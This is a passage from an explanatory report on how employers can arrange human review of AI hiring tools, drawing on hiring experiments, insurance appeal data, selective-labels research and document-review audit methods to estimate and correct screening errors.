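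The benefit is plausible, though, because the interviews revealed gaps in skill that a careful reading of the CV could not. In the second experiment, the AI rated 21% of those who completed the interview "Not Familiar" with at least one required skill they had listed. An independent developer reviewed 60 of the interviews without seeing the AI's ratings and agreed with 96% of those ratings on whether the candidate had shown any skill.

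The interview ratings improved predictions most for junior candidates, whose CVs were less informative. Using the platform's past data, the researchers measured how well a statistical model could predict who would pass the final interview. Their measure was the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen candidate who passed above one who failed. Adding the interview ratings raised it from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates, but only from 0.78 to 0.86 for others.

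However, these recruiters were mostly not checking the AI. The report linked to the video and transcript, but recruiters typically did not open the link. In the second experiment, they could also see whether the AI had given a candidate a "pass". They chose better candidates because the AI's ratings were informative and they believed them. If the AI had misunderstood a candidate's accent and rated them too low, the recruiter would probably have believed the low rating.

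The improvement had drawbacks for applicants. About 75% of those invited in the second experiment, or 19,133 people, did not complete the interview. Recruiters could still shortlist them but in practice did not consider them. Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent about 53 hours on interviews for every hour of recruiter time saved.

The people who dropped out were not clearly less able. After controlling for CV quality and other characteristics, the researchers found no significant relationship between a person's predicted chance of passing the AI interview and dropping out. Five months later, 16% of a sample of the dropouts listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who had completed the interview and failed. The researchers think the people who completed it were looking for work more actively. That may be useful to an employer, but it also means some suitable people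 probably left because they were busy. Another experiment, which Aka and colleagues cite, found that requiring an AI-evaluated interview deterred the best-qualified applicants and women most.

### Looking beyond the AI's list

A recruiter who chooses only from an AI's list cannot pick someone the AI left off it. At Jobindex, the Danish job portal, recruiters can also search the CV database themselves. Kaya and Bogers used this to compare how men and women fared in 58,765 recruitment jobs over 27 months. Recruiters looked at the AI's list in 37,070 of these jobs and skipped it in the rest.

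The comparison uses the ratio of a woman's chance of being selected to a man's. A ratio of 1 means the chances were equal, and a lower ratio means women were less likely to be selected.

| How the candidates were selected | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top candidates, with no recruiter involved | 0.70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters searching without looking at the list | 0.81 |
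| Recruiters searching after looking at the list | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted in jobs where recruiters looked at the list | 0.85 |

Recruiters who chose from the AI's list picked a more balanced group than the list itself, but the result was no more balanced than when recruiters ignored the list. The most balanced group was the candidates they found by searching further afterwards. The imbalance shrank as recruiters looked more closely at candidates. In jobs where they used the list, the ratio rose from 0.73 among candidates whose summaries they saw to 0.78 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted.

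This evidence is favourable and, unlike the laboratory experiments, comes from real recruiters doing their normal work. But the recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the ratio. The paper also overstates the benefit of using the list at all, giving the gap between 0.854 and 0.813 as 0.063 when it is 0.041.

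It is unclear how the recruiters achieved the improvement. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and sex from them, so they could not just have picked more women. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, consciously or not. A simpler possibility is that a keyword search finds different people than the AI does.

The ratio also compares the people selected with everyone in the database, whether or not they were suitable for the job, so a ratio closer to 1 does not prove that recruiters corrected mistakes. The more balanced selections did not get fewer positive replies from candidates, which is at least reassuring.

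### Checking acceptances and checking rejections

None of these experiments reports separately how often reviewers corrected wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. The difference matters a great deal to employers, because rejections usually far outnumber acceptances and most rejections are right.

Take the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 100 of them suitable. The tool advances 70 suitable and 80 unsuitable people, and rejects 30 suitable and 820 unsuitable ones. Suppose reviewers perform about as well as the recruiters with the better AI in Dell'Acqua's experiment, catching half of the tool's mistakes and wrongly overturning 22% of its correct decisions. The result depends on which files they review:

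| Files reviewed | Suitable people advanced | Unsuitable people advanced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 80 |
| Advanced only | 55 | 40 |
| Rejected only | 85 | 260 |
| All | 70 | 220 |

When reviewers check only the files the tool advanced, they halve the number of unsuitable people who go forward, but they also turn away 15 more suitable people and cannot bring back any of the 30 the tool rejected. When they review every file, they advance no more suitable people than the tool did alone, and almost three times as many unsuitable ones.

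Real reviewers would not behave exactly like this. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could select as many people as they liked, but a recruiter with 40 interview slots would be much choosier. The rates may also be quite different for rejected files than for advanced ones.

When reviewers read the rejected files, the result depends heavily on how well they recognise the 820 correct rejections. If they still caught half of the mistakes but overturned only 2% of the correct rejections, they would bring back 15 suitable people and about 16 unsuitable ones. The employer would then interview 31 more people, nearly half of them suitable, which is about the same proportion as among the people the tool advanced.

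## How should human review be arranged?

An employer can have recruiters review every application before deciding, review only the uncertain ones, take a second look at rejections, or review a case only when the applicant asks. Each arrangement lets reviewers catch different mistakes, and each can turn into rubber-stamping in a different way. Employers with many applicants will probably get the most from their recruiters' time by having them read the applications just above and just below the cut-off without seeing the AI's scores. Review on request is also worth offering, but it is a poor substitute because few applicants ask for it.

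### What each arrangement costs

The tool in the hiring example advances 150 of 1,000 applicants, 80 of them unsuitable, and rejects 850, 30 of them suitable. The table combines these figures with the probabilities from the discussion of thresholds. Those probabilities describe the same tool if its single cut-off lies between 0.12 and 0.30. Reading a file takes three minutes, and handling a request takes half an hour because someone has to find the file, read it closely and write a reply.

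| Arrangement | Files read | Hours | False rejections within reach | False acceptances within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Uncertain cases (0.05 to 0.90) | 380 | 19 | 24 | 79 |
| All rejections | 850 | 42.5 | 30 | 0 |
| The 250 highest-scoring rejections | 250 | 12.5 | 24 | 0 |
| On request, if 1% of rejected applicants ask | 9 | 4.5 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| On request, if 11.5% ask | 98 | 49 | 3 or 4 | 0 |

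Real reviewers would find fewer mistakes than this and would overturn some correct decisions. The rows on requests are based on the assumption that suitable applicants are no more likely than others to make one. The 11.5% figure comes from US health insurance. If the same share of job applicants made requests, handling them would take almost as long as reading every file.

### Reviewing every case before the decision

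In this arrangement the recruiter reads each file and decides before any email goes out. It is the only one of the four in which the recruiter reviews the tool's confident mistakes in both directions, including the scores below 0.05 that it gave to six suitable people.

Human review fails when there are too many files. In the first of the recruitment experiments by Aka and colleagues, no recruiter had more than 266 candidates to review. The second followed the normal procedure for the job, which gave recruiters thousands of applicants to review. The researchers call filtering by rule of thumb "unavoidable" at that scale.

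According to KFF Health News, ProPublica and other outlets reported that health insurers used algorithms to deny claims and treatment requests rapidly, apparently with little review by a doctor. Cigna is among the insurers being sued over how they deny claims. Its chief executive told a congressional committee in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial", and a spokesperson said the denial process "is not powered by AI". Neither statement shows whether a doctor read the files. A simple rule can propose denials as fast as AI can, and a doctor can approve denials from either one without reading the files.

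### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

In this arrangement, a recruiter decides only the 380 cases in the review band, before those applicants hear anything. If the scores are right, the recruiter could catch nearly all the tool's mistakes in 38% of the reading time. But nobody reads the files of applicants the tool is confidently wrong about, such as the former ship's officer with an unfamiliar CV.

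This arrangement works less well when recruiters rely on the AI's score to decide cases for which the score was too uncertain. A recruiter who sees 0.08 beside a name has an easy reason to reject the applicant, but in many of these cases the CV doesn't contain enough information and somebody should ask the applicant for more. Seeing AI advice seems to make people less willing to say they don't know. In one of the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants withheld judgment 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, the figures were 39% and 7%. An employer could therefore hide the score until the recruiter has either decided or marked the file as needing more information.

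### Taking a second look at rejections

A recruiter can also review each of the tool's rejections before it becomes final, while the applicants the tool advances go straight to interview. This suits the early stages of hiring, where interviewers will catch most of the wrongly advanced applicants anyway.

An employer with limited time should start with the rejected applicants who scored highest. Among the top 250, 24 are suitable, so a perfect reviewer needs about half an hour of reading to find each suitable applicant. Among the other 600, only six are suitable, and finding each one takes five hours. The employer should still read a sample of those 600 to check whether the scores are right.

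A recruiter who reviews all 850 rejections will find that the tool is right 27 times out of 28. After a few hundred files, clicking "confirm" becomes a habit. Seeing every applicant already labeled a reject makes this worse.

One remedy is to mix the 250 best-scoring rejections with the 150 applicants the tool advanced, remove the scores and labels, and have the recruiter judge all 400. This takes 20 hours, one more than reviewing the uncertain cases, and gives the recruiter a chance to correct 24 false rejections and all 80 false acceptances. The recruiter can't just agree with the tool, because the files don't show what it decided, but a recruiter in a hurry can still skim them.

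### Waiting for people to ask

With review on request, the rejection takes effect first, and a person opens the file only if the applicant objects. The reviewer can therefore find only mistakes that applicants suspect and challenge.

US health insurance has the best figures on how often people appeal decisions. Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation in 2024, according to KFF. Only 11.5% of those denials were appealed, but the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those.

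Insurers overturned about four in five of the denials that people appealed, but the error rate among all denials is unknown because most were never appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, about 115 led to an appeal, and insurers overturned 93 of these and upheld 22. If overturned denials were mistakes and upheld ones were not, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 9%, if the other 885 denials were all correct, to 98%, if they were all mistakes.

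The true figure is probably below 81%, since patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But some people with strong cases will have been too ill to appeal or unaware that they could. An overturned denial wasn't always a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment, in which case the insurer may have been right to deny it at the time.

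Other insurance schemes have very different success rates. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans bought through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Its figures are for bills after treatment, and only 5% of insurers' reasons for denying them concerned medical necessity, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for prior authorisation.

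| Type of denial | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Its non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Its medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2024 | Under 1% | About 34% |

The two rows for particular services in traditional Medicare are the most useful for employers. People appealed ambulance denials often and usually lost. They hardly ever appealed equipment denials, but won nearly two-thirds of the time when they did. An employer that takes few requests for human review as a sign that its tool works well could overlook the jobs where the tool makes the most mistakes.

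Many people don't know that they can ask for a review. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Job applicants are in a worse position than patients because they have no doctor to argue for them, they often don't know that software rejected them, and applying elsewhere may be less trouble than objecting.

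An employer can improve this at little cost by using the rejection email to say that software made the decision, name the requirement the applicant seemed to miss and link to a form for requesting a review. Naming the requirement helps suitable applicants decide to ask, since someone who holds the licence the tool failed to find will recognise the mistake. If suitable applicants were three times as likely to ask as unsuitable ones, 98 requests would include about ten from the 30 suitable applicants the tool rejected, compared with three or four if all were equally likely to ask. The employer should also keep some interview slots open until the deadline for requests.

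Human review on request becomes a rubber stamp when the reviewer checks only that the software applied its threshold correctly, as in the credit card example in Colorado's draft rules.

### What a reviewer needs

The framework for human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates noticing a problem from being able to act on it. To notice a problem, reviewers need the right information and the ability to detect and interpret signs of trouble in it. To act, they need authority, skill, willingness and a practical way to intervene.

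Authority is the easiest of these to grant on paper. A recruiter may have a button that reverses a rejection, but it changes little if using it requires a manager's approval or if no interview slots are left.

Reviewers also need the applicant's CV and original answers, and more detail from the AI does not replace them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides were of correct advice. Of the several ways of presenting the advice that were tested, one made participants more trusting than another did, but no better at telling good advice from bad. They followed more of the correct advice (77% rather than 68%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35% rather than 44%).

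What employers tell reviewers about an AI tool affects how much they check its output. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had people choose applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some were told the system could make errors, some were reminded that they were responsible for the decision, and the rest got only general information. The warning led to more checking, but the reminder did not. People who checked more also picked more suitable applicants, though this is only a correlation. A recruiter's briefing should therefore include real examples of the tool's mistakes, and employers shouldn't expect much from a policy that only declares recruiters accountable.

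The most informative experiment on reviewers' competence and the burden of disagreeing comes from outside hiring. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Similarly, a recruiter with no nursing background may notice a wrong date in a nurse's CV but miss that the tool has misread a qualification. For specialised jobs, the reviewer should know the work.

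Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked the AI wrong. They marked it wrong less often than the others, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct answers. Their overall accuracy was no worse, and by one measure slightly better (68% against 66%). The extra work made people agree with the AI more, which is harmful or helpful depending on how good the AI is. An employer that requires written reasons only from recruiters who overturn a rejection is pushing them to confirm it. Asking for one sentence either way would remove most of the bias, but would add some time to every file.

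It is less clear whether paying people to be accurate helps. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate 10% and found no meaningful effect, but the sum was small and most people had little chance of winning it. In the experiments on saying "I don't know", money made people more willing to override the AI and improved their accuracy. Before trying bonuses, an employer should check that its existing targets don't penalize careful review. A recruiter who is judged on files per hour loses out by stopping to disagree with the AI, even if company policy encourages disagreement.

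Extra time helps only if people use it to check. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time and accuracy, though slower participants were more accurate after adjustment for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI. The slower participants also marked more correct answers as wrong. A minimum reading time would stop a recruiter from confirming a rejection in seven seconds, but it wouldn't ensure that the recruiter used the time to check the decision.

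### Should the recruiter judge before seeing the score?

If recruiters record a verdict before they see the AI's, they can't simply copy it. The best evidence on whether this leads to better decisions comes from medicine.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look at 40 X-rays of dogs and mark which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight gave their own answers before seeing it and could then revise them. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed 71% of the time and the second 65%.

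Answering first helped people reject bad advice but also led them to reject some good advice. On the findings where experts seldom disagree, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96%. With so few participants, these differences could easily be due to chance. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image, so answering first did not noticeably slow people down.

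The radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those where they and the AI had disagreed. This is a problem if an employer hopes a recruiter will reconsider after seeing a surprising score. Sending such disagreements to a second recruiter would probably work better.

Doctors were more flexible in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a trial in which 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who used the AI from the start scored 85%. Those who worked alone first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's assessment. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. In the other group, scores on those two parts rose in 52 cases after the doctors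 consulted the AI and fell in 12.

These doctors probably revised more partly because the AI wrote a comparison of the two assessments and criticised each, while the radiologists saw only a flag and a confidence figure. If a recruiter and a tool disagree about an applicant, a note that "the CV lists the licence under education" is more useful than a score of 0.70.

The person can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues saw signs that the AI's assessment, which was meant to be independent, leaned towards answers the doctor had already pasted in, even though it was instructed to analyse the case first. An employer that wants two independent opinions should have the software score the application before giving it the recruiter's verdict.

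When recruiters review rejections, it makes sense for them to judge each application before seeing the tool's score. The review is meant to find people the tool wrongly rejected, and a recruiter who has already seen a low score is less likely to find them. Judging first also leaves a record of the recruiter's independent judgment, although the tool's advice on earlier files may still have influenced it. The case for judging first is much weaker when the tool is clearly better than the recruiter and the aim is accuracy across all applicants.

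### Oversight beyond the single file

Reviewing files one at a time is a poor way to find patterns, however the review is arranged. If a tool scores applicants with poor microphones ten points too low, each score may look plausible on its own. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm, systemic oversight tracks the system's behavior across many cases, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In every layer, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene.

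The worked example for hiring is a tool that transcribes recorded video interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. It was trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores.

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
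| Real-time | The hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | A technician | Accuracy and fairness measures, and shifts in scores between groups | Warn the others or stop the tool |
| Compliance | Compliance officers | Whether reported problems are fairness issues | Warn the others, stop the tool and propose fixes |

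The layers of review depend on each other. A hiring manager who hears a garbled recording can keep that applicant from being wrongly rejected, but only the technician is likely to notice that non-native speakers' scores have dropped since an update. The technician may not know whether the drop is unlawful discrimination, which is for the compliance officers to judge.

The example also has weaknesses that an employer should fix before copying it. The hiring manager is both the tool's user and its first overseer, and answers to a group leader for finishing quickly. Gaube and colleagues list the number of applicants and the limited time as reasons mistakes may go unnoticed. The manager's warning tool covers only sound and transcription, so it would not flag scoring errors with other causes, such as a bias in the 1,000 earlier cases.

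The example also doesn't specify when anyone must act. All the overseers use their own discretion, and both the technician and the compliance officers may stop the tool, so each could wait for the other. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for hiring, they found a risk of this kind, with responsibility spread across two designated overseers. An employer could reduce this risk by naming one person who must suspend automatic rejections when, say, the gap in average scores between two groups passes a preset limit.

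The framework is a planning tool whose usefulness has had only limited testing. The researchers applied the template to hiring and three other fields and report that it exposed gaps in responsibility, but they did not measure whether organisations that use it make fewer mistakes.

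## How can mistakes be found among people who were rejected?

An employer can look for people it wrongly rejected by reading a random sample of rejected applicants' files, or by interviewing a few applicants it would normally turn down. Performance reviews and other staff records don't help, because they cover only the people it hired. Reading a sample of 100 files takes about five hours and will expose a very bad screening tool, but it gives only a rough idea of how many suitable people an average tool turns away.

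### What hiring records leave out

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels". A label is the known outcome of a case. In the paper's main example, bail, a court only learns whether a defendant would come back for the hearing if the judge releases them.

In the hiring example, the tool advances 150 of 1,000 applicants, and later stages show that 70 of the 150 are suitable. The employer's records would be the same whether the 850 rejected applicants included 0, 30 or 300 suitable people.

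The gap is one-sided, so it is easy to overlook when testing a new tool on old files. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while consulting on small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the AI was stricter than the loan officer, but when the AI would have lent and the officer had refused, there was no loan to check. An employer can likewise find out which of its good hires a new tool would have rejected, but not which rejected applicants would have been good hires.

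Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial remedy called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose two recruiters each get 100 similar applications, and one invites 30 people to interview while the other invites ten. The tool picks the ten people it rates highest from the lenient recruiter's 30. Both these ten and the strict recruiter's ten were interviewed, so the employer can compare how they did. This shows whether the tool chooses better than the strict recruiter, but it gives no information about the 70 people the lenient recruiter rejected.

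Another approach is to use the results of accepted people to estimate how rejected people with similar files would have done. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual methods assume everyone had some chance of acceptance, which is rarely true. Software with a fixed cut-off breaks this assumption because nobody below the cut-off has any chance. A recruiter may also have rejected people for reasons that the data don't contain. In that situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range for some measures of error, and needs stronger assumptions to give a single figure.

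A randomised trial lets an organisation compare the errors of two processes without knowing how the rejected people would have done. D'Amour explains this result, which comes from Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose an employer randomly sends 1,000 applicants to recruiters with an AI tool and another 1,000 to recruiters without one. Random assignment means the two groups of applicants should include roughly the same number of suitable people. If the recruiters with the tool advance 70 suitable people and the others advance 55, the recruiters without it must have rejected about 15 more. The employer still doesn't know how many suitable people either group of recruiters rejected in total.

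The trial shows less exactly what the tool would do alone. If the tool would have advanced 60 people the recruiters rejected, anywhere from none to all of them could be suitable.

### Interviewing some uncertain candidates on purpose

A firm that interviews only the applicants with the highest predictions never learns whether it is wrong about the rest. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested an algorithm that gives some interviews to applicants whose predictions are uncertain, so that the firm learns about kinds of applicants it knows little about.

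The algorithm adds a bonus to each applicant's predicted chance of being hired. The bonus is larger for people who differ more from those in the training data, and it shrinks as the firm interviews more people like them. As a simplified example, suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 10%, but the first prediction is based on 1,000 similar people and the second on ten. The true chance could plausibly be as high as about 12% for the first applicant and 29% for the second. A standard algorithm would rank them equally, but this one ranks the second higher.

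The researchers used 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large US company, which rejected 95% of applicants after reading their CVs. They trained the algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, then simulated choices among the 39,947 that arrived from January 2018 to April 2019. Each algorithm picked as many people as the company's recruiters had and updated its predictions after every 100 applicants.

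| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
| Algorithm with the bonus | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |

Both algorithms did much better than the recruiters at picking people the company would hire. The standard algorithm more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while the one with the bonus more than doubled it. The bonus may have made the algorithm worse at picking people the company would hire, since the estimated hiring rate was five points lower with it.

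The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates because the company had never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues estimated those people's chances of being hired from similar applicants who did get interviews. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had rejected people for good reasons that the data didn't contain. The researchers could check for this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. The people strict recruiters chose did no better than those lenient recruiters chose, which suggests that the recruiters were not detecting weaknesses that were missing from the data.

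The study was a simulation on old records, which limited what the algorithms could learn. If an algorithm selected 50 theatre graduates for interviews but the company had interviewed only five, it could learn only from those five. The study counted applicants as "good" if the company made an offer and they accepted, so any bias in the company's interviews affects the results. The algorithms used race, ethnicity and sex as inputs, which would be legally risky for an employer. A version of the bonus algorithm without those inputs still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

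Li and colleagues also describe a common way of building hiring models that worsens the problem of selective labels. Some developers record everyone the firm did not interview as unsuitable. A model trained on such data treats every past rejection as correct, including the mistaken ones.

An employer could try exploration at little expense by reserving a few interview slots for unusual applicants just below the cut-off. But their success rate would not show how many suitable people the tool rejects overall, because the employer picked them for being promising and unusual. To estimate that number, the employer would need a random sample of rejected applicants.

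### Reading a random sample of the rejected files

The tool in the example rejects 850 people, 30 of whom are suitable, but the employer doesn't know that number. Suppose a recruiter picks 100 of the 850 files at random, reads them without seeing the scores and finds three suitable people. The best estimate is then that 3% of the rejected applicants, or about 26 people, are suitable.

The 95% interval around that estimate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, or roughly 5 to 72 people. If the true rate were 8.5%, only one sample in 40 would contain three or fewer suitable people, and if it were 0.6%, only one in 40 would contain three or more.

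Because few applicants were suitable, even a 3% rate can mean that the tool missed a large share of them. It advanced 70 suitable people, so if it rejected another 26, it missed 27% of the suitable applicants. At the ends of the interval, that share would be 7% or 51%. After five hours of reading, the employer still can't be sure whether the tool is good or rejects half of the suitable applicants.

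Finding nobody suitable would be only partly reassuring, because even if 3% of the pile were suitable, about one random sample in 20 would contain none of them. The formula Lonkar gives for samples without errors puts the upper limit on the suitable share at 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%, which is about 25 people. This limit allows a 5% chance of error on one side only. The method used to calculate the interval for three finds would give a limit of 3.6%, or 31 people.

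An employer can narrow the range by building up a larger sample over time. If it reads 100 rejected files for each of ten vacancies and finds 30 suitable people, the estimate is still 3%, but the interval shrinks to between about 2% and 4.3%. The combined figure means little unless the jobs and the tool are similar across vacancies. Lonkar gives a related warning that invoices from the same supplier tend to share errors, so treating them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

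These calculations assume the recruiter judges every file correctly, which is probably the weakest part of the audit. If the recruiter wrongly approves 2% of unsuitable people, a sample of 100 will produce about two false finds, nearly as many as the real ones. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the better AI wrongly approved 22%. At that rate, the sample would produce about 21 false finds, and the audit would be useless.

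The employer should therefore interview or test the people the recruiter picks out, ideally without telling the interviewer that the tool rejected them. This takes a few hours and provides some of the missing outcomes. It doesn't help with suitable people whom the recruiter also overlooked, so it is worth having a second recruiter read the same 100 files independently.

### How lawyers check the documents they discard

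In US lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, sometimes from among millions of emails. Lawyers use search terms or AI to find them and set the rest aside. To check for relevant documents they missed, they read a random sample of the rest. This check is called an elusion test. The share of relevant documents in the sample is the elusion rate, which corresponds to the 3% in the hiring audit.

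Lawyers have good reason not to rely on their impressions of how much a search has found. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they were actually finding about 20%. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells document review software, but they did not conduct the 1985 study.

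Courts sometimes require the test. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* (2018) describes *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, in which the judge ordered a random sample large enough for 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. The side producing the documents had to show that its search was reasonable. Samples of this kind usually contain 1,000 to 2,400 documents, far more than most employers would read for one vacancy.

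Even a large sample can leave many mistakes unfound, as in a patent dispute over fans. According to the July 2023 order in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, published by FindLaw, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of about 590,000 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The court's special master, Philip Favro, calculated that about 530 relevant documents could remain in the pile, which had since grown to 662,502. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, it is consistent with any number from about 70 to 2,000.

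O2COOL then asked for a search that combined two people's names with words about the product. The search returned 28 documents, all relevant and none of them in the sample. Favro called the low elusion rate potentially misleading and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search.

Employers can copy this combination of random sampling and targeted searching. If the 100 sampled files include a suitable former ship's officer, the employer should search the other 750 for people with maritime or military careers. The random sample shows roughly how many suitable people were rejected, and the search finds more of them.

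O2COOL was also the opposing side, a role that nobody has in hiring. It learned the sample's size and contents, and it knew which names to search for. Rejected applicants don't know that an audit took place. An employer could give the results to an outside auditor and allow the auditor to request further searches, though few employers are likely to volunteer.

### Test files and override rates

An employer can also check its reviewers and its tool with CVs it already knows to be suitable or unsuitable. It might take the CVs of employees who have done well in the job, with their permission, change the identifying details, and add CVs that several experts agree are unsuitable. It then places these among the rejected files waiting for review and records which rejections the reviewer reverses.

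Employers often look at the override rate instead, because their software already records it. But that rate alone doesn't show whether the tool is good or the reviewer is inattentive. In the table, three employers each have 850 rejections and nine overrides, a rate of about 1%. The last column shows what would happen if each planted 20 suitable people among the rejections.

| Suitable people the tool rejected | What the reviewer does | Suitable people recovered | Suitable people still rejected | Test files reversed |
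|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Reads every file and makes no mistakes | 9 | 0 | 20 of 20 |
| 30 | Reads three files in ten and confirms the rest | 9 | 21 | About 6 of 20 |
| 30 | Reverses nine rejections at random | 0 | 30 | 0 of 20 |

Lonkar's framework for document processing avoids this problem by recording separately whether a reviewer corrected a machine error, accepted one, changed a correct result to a wrong one, or referred an unclear case to someone else. To tell corrections from new errors, an employer needs test files for both suitable and unsuitable applicants, because a reviewer who reversed every rejection would score perfectly on the suitable ones.

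Override rates are still useful for comparisons. If an employer assigns files to recruiters at random and one recruiter reverses 6% of rejections while another reverses 1%, at least one of them is probably making many mistakes. A sudden fall in the override rate from 4% to 0.5% is also worth investigating, particularly if the number of applications has just doubled.

A reviewer who reverses the decision in ten of 20 test files could plausibly have a true reversal rate anywhere from 27% to 73%, so the employer should combine results over several months before judging anyone. Reviewers may recognise test files that are badly made or appear too often. The employer must also remove the files before they take up interview slots.

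### Comparing selection rates between groups

The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Employers can calculate it despite selective labels because they don't have to know who was suitable. Suppose the 1,000 applicants are 400 women and 600 men, and the tool advances 48 women and 102 men. The rates are 12% and 17%, so the ratio is 0.12 ÷ 0.17, or about 0.71.

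Under a guideline that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is generally a sign of adverse impact. The tool would have had to advance 55 women instead of 48 to get above 0.8. If the true rates were equal, a gap of five percentage points among this many applicants would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

The ratio is much less reliable when the numbers are small. If an employer advances 5 of 40 women and 10 of 60 men, the ratio is 0.75. Advancing one more woman would raise it to 0.90.

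A low ratio shows the employer where to look for mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the tool is making any, since the groups may differ in their qualifications. The tool could also be making mistakes when the ratio is 1. To check, the employer could read 100 files from the 352 rejected women and 100 from the 498 rejected men. If it finds many more suitable people among the women, the tool is probably underrating women.

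Employers should calculate the ratio before and after human review. Suppose recruiters reread the rejected files and advance another 12 women and six men. The rates become 15% for women and 18% for men, and the ratio rises to 0.83. An employer that looked only at the final result would see no problem, although the tool's ratio is still 0.71. If nobody reread the files in a busy month, the final ratio would fall back to 0.71.

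Recruiters can also introduce a gap. If the tool advances 60 of 400 women and 90 of 600 men, both rates are 15% and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If recruiters then invite 12 of those 60 women and 28 of those 90 men to interview, the ratio falls to 0.64. A vendor's audit of the tool alone would miss this. At Jobindex, by contrast, the gap was smaller after recruiters had made their choices.

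The ICO wants employers to monitor more for fairness and bias. Employers could start with little effort by calculating two ratios for each vacancy, or for each month if the numbers are small.

### When should someone stop the tool?

A tool that passed its checks in January may be unreliable by June. This is called drift, and it can happen when the vendor replaces the underlying model, the job changes, or applicants start writing their CVs differently.

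Rerunning the same test files helps to identify the cause. If their scores have changed, the tool has changed. If their scores are the same but the share of applicants the tool advances has fallen from 15% to 10%, the applicants are probably different. That might be harmless if, for instance, a new advertisement attracted more unqualified people. Test files should score well above or well below the cut-off, since small random variations can move a borderline file across it.

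As with the thresholds for automatic decisions, an employer should decide what counts as an alarm before it sees the results. Ahmadia and colleagues give lawyers the same advice.

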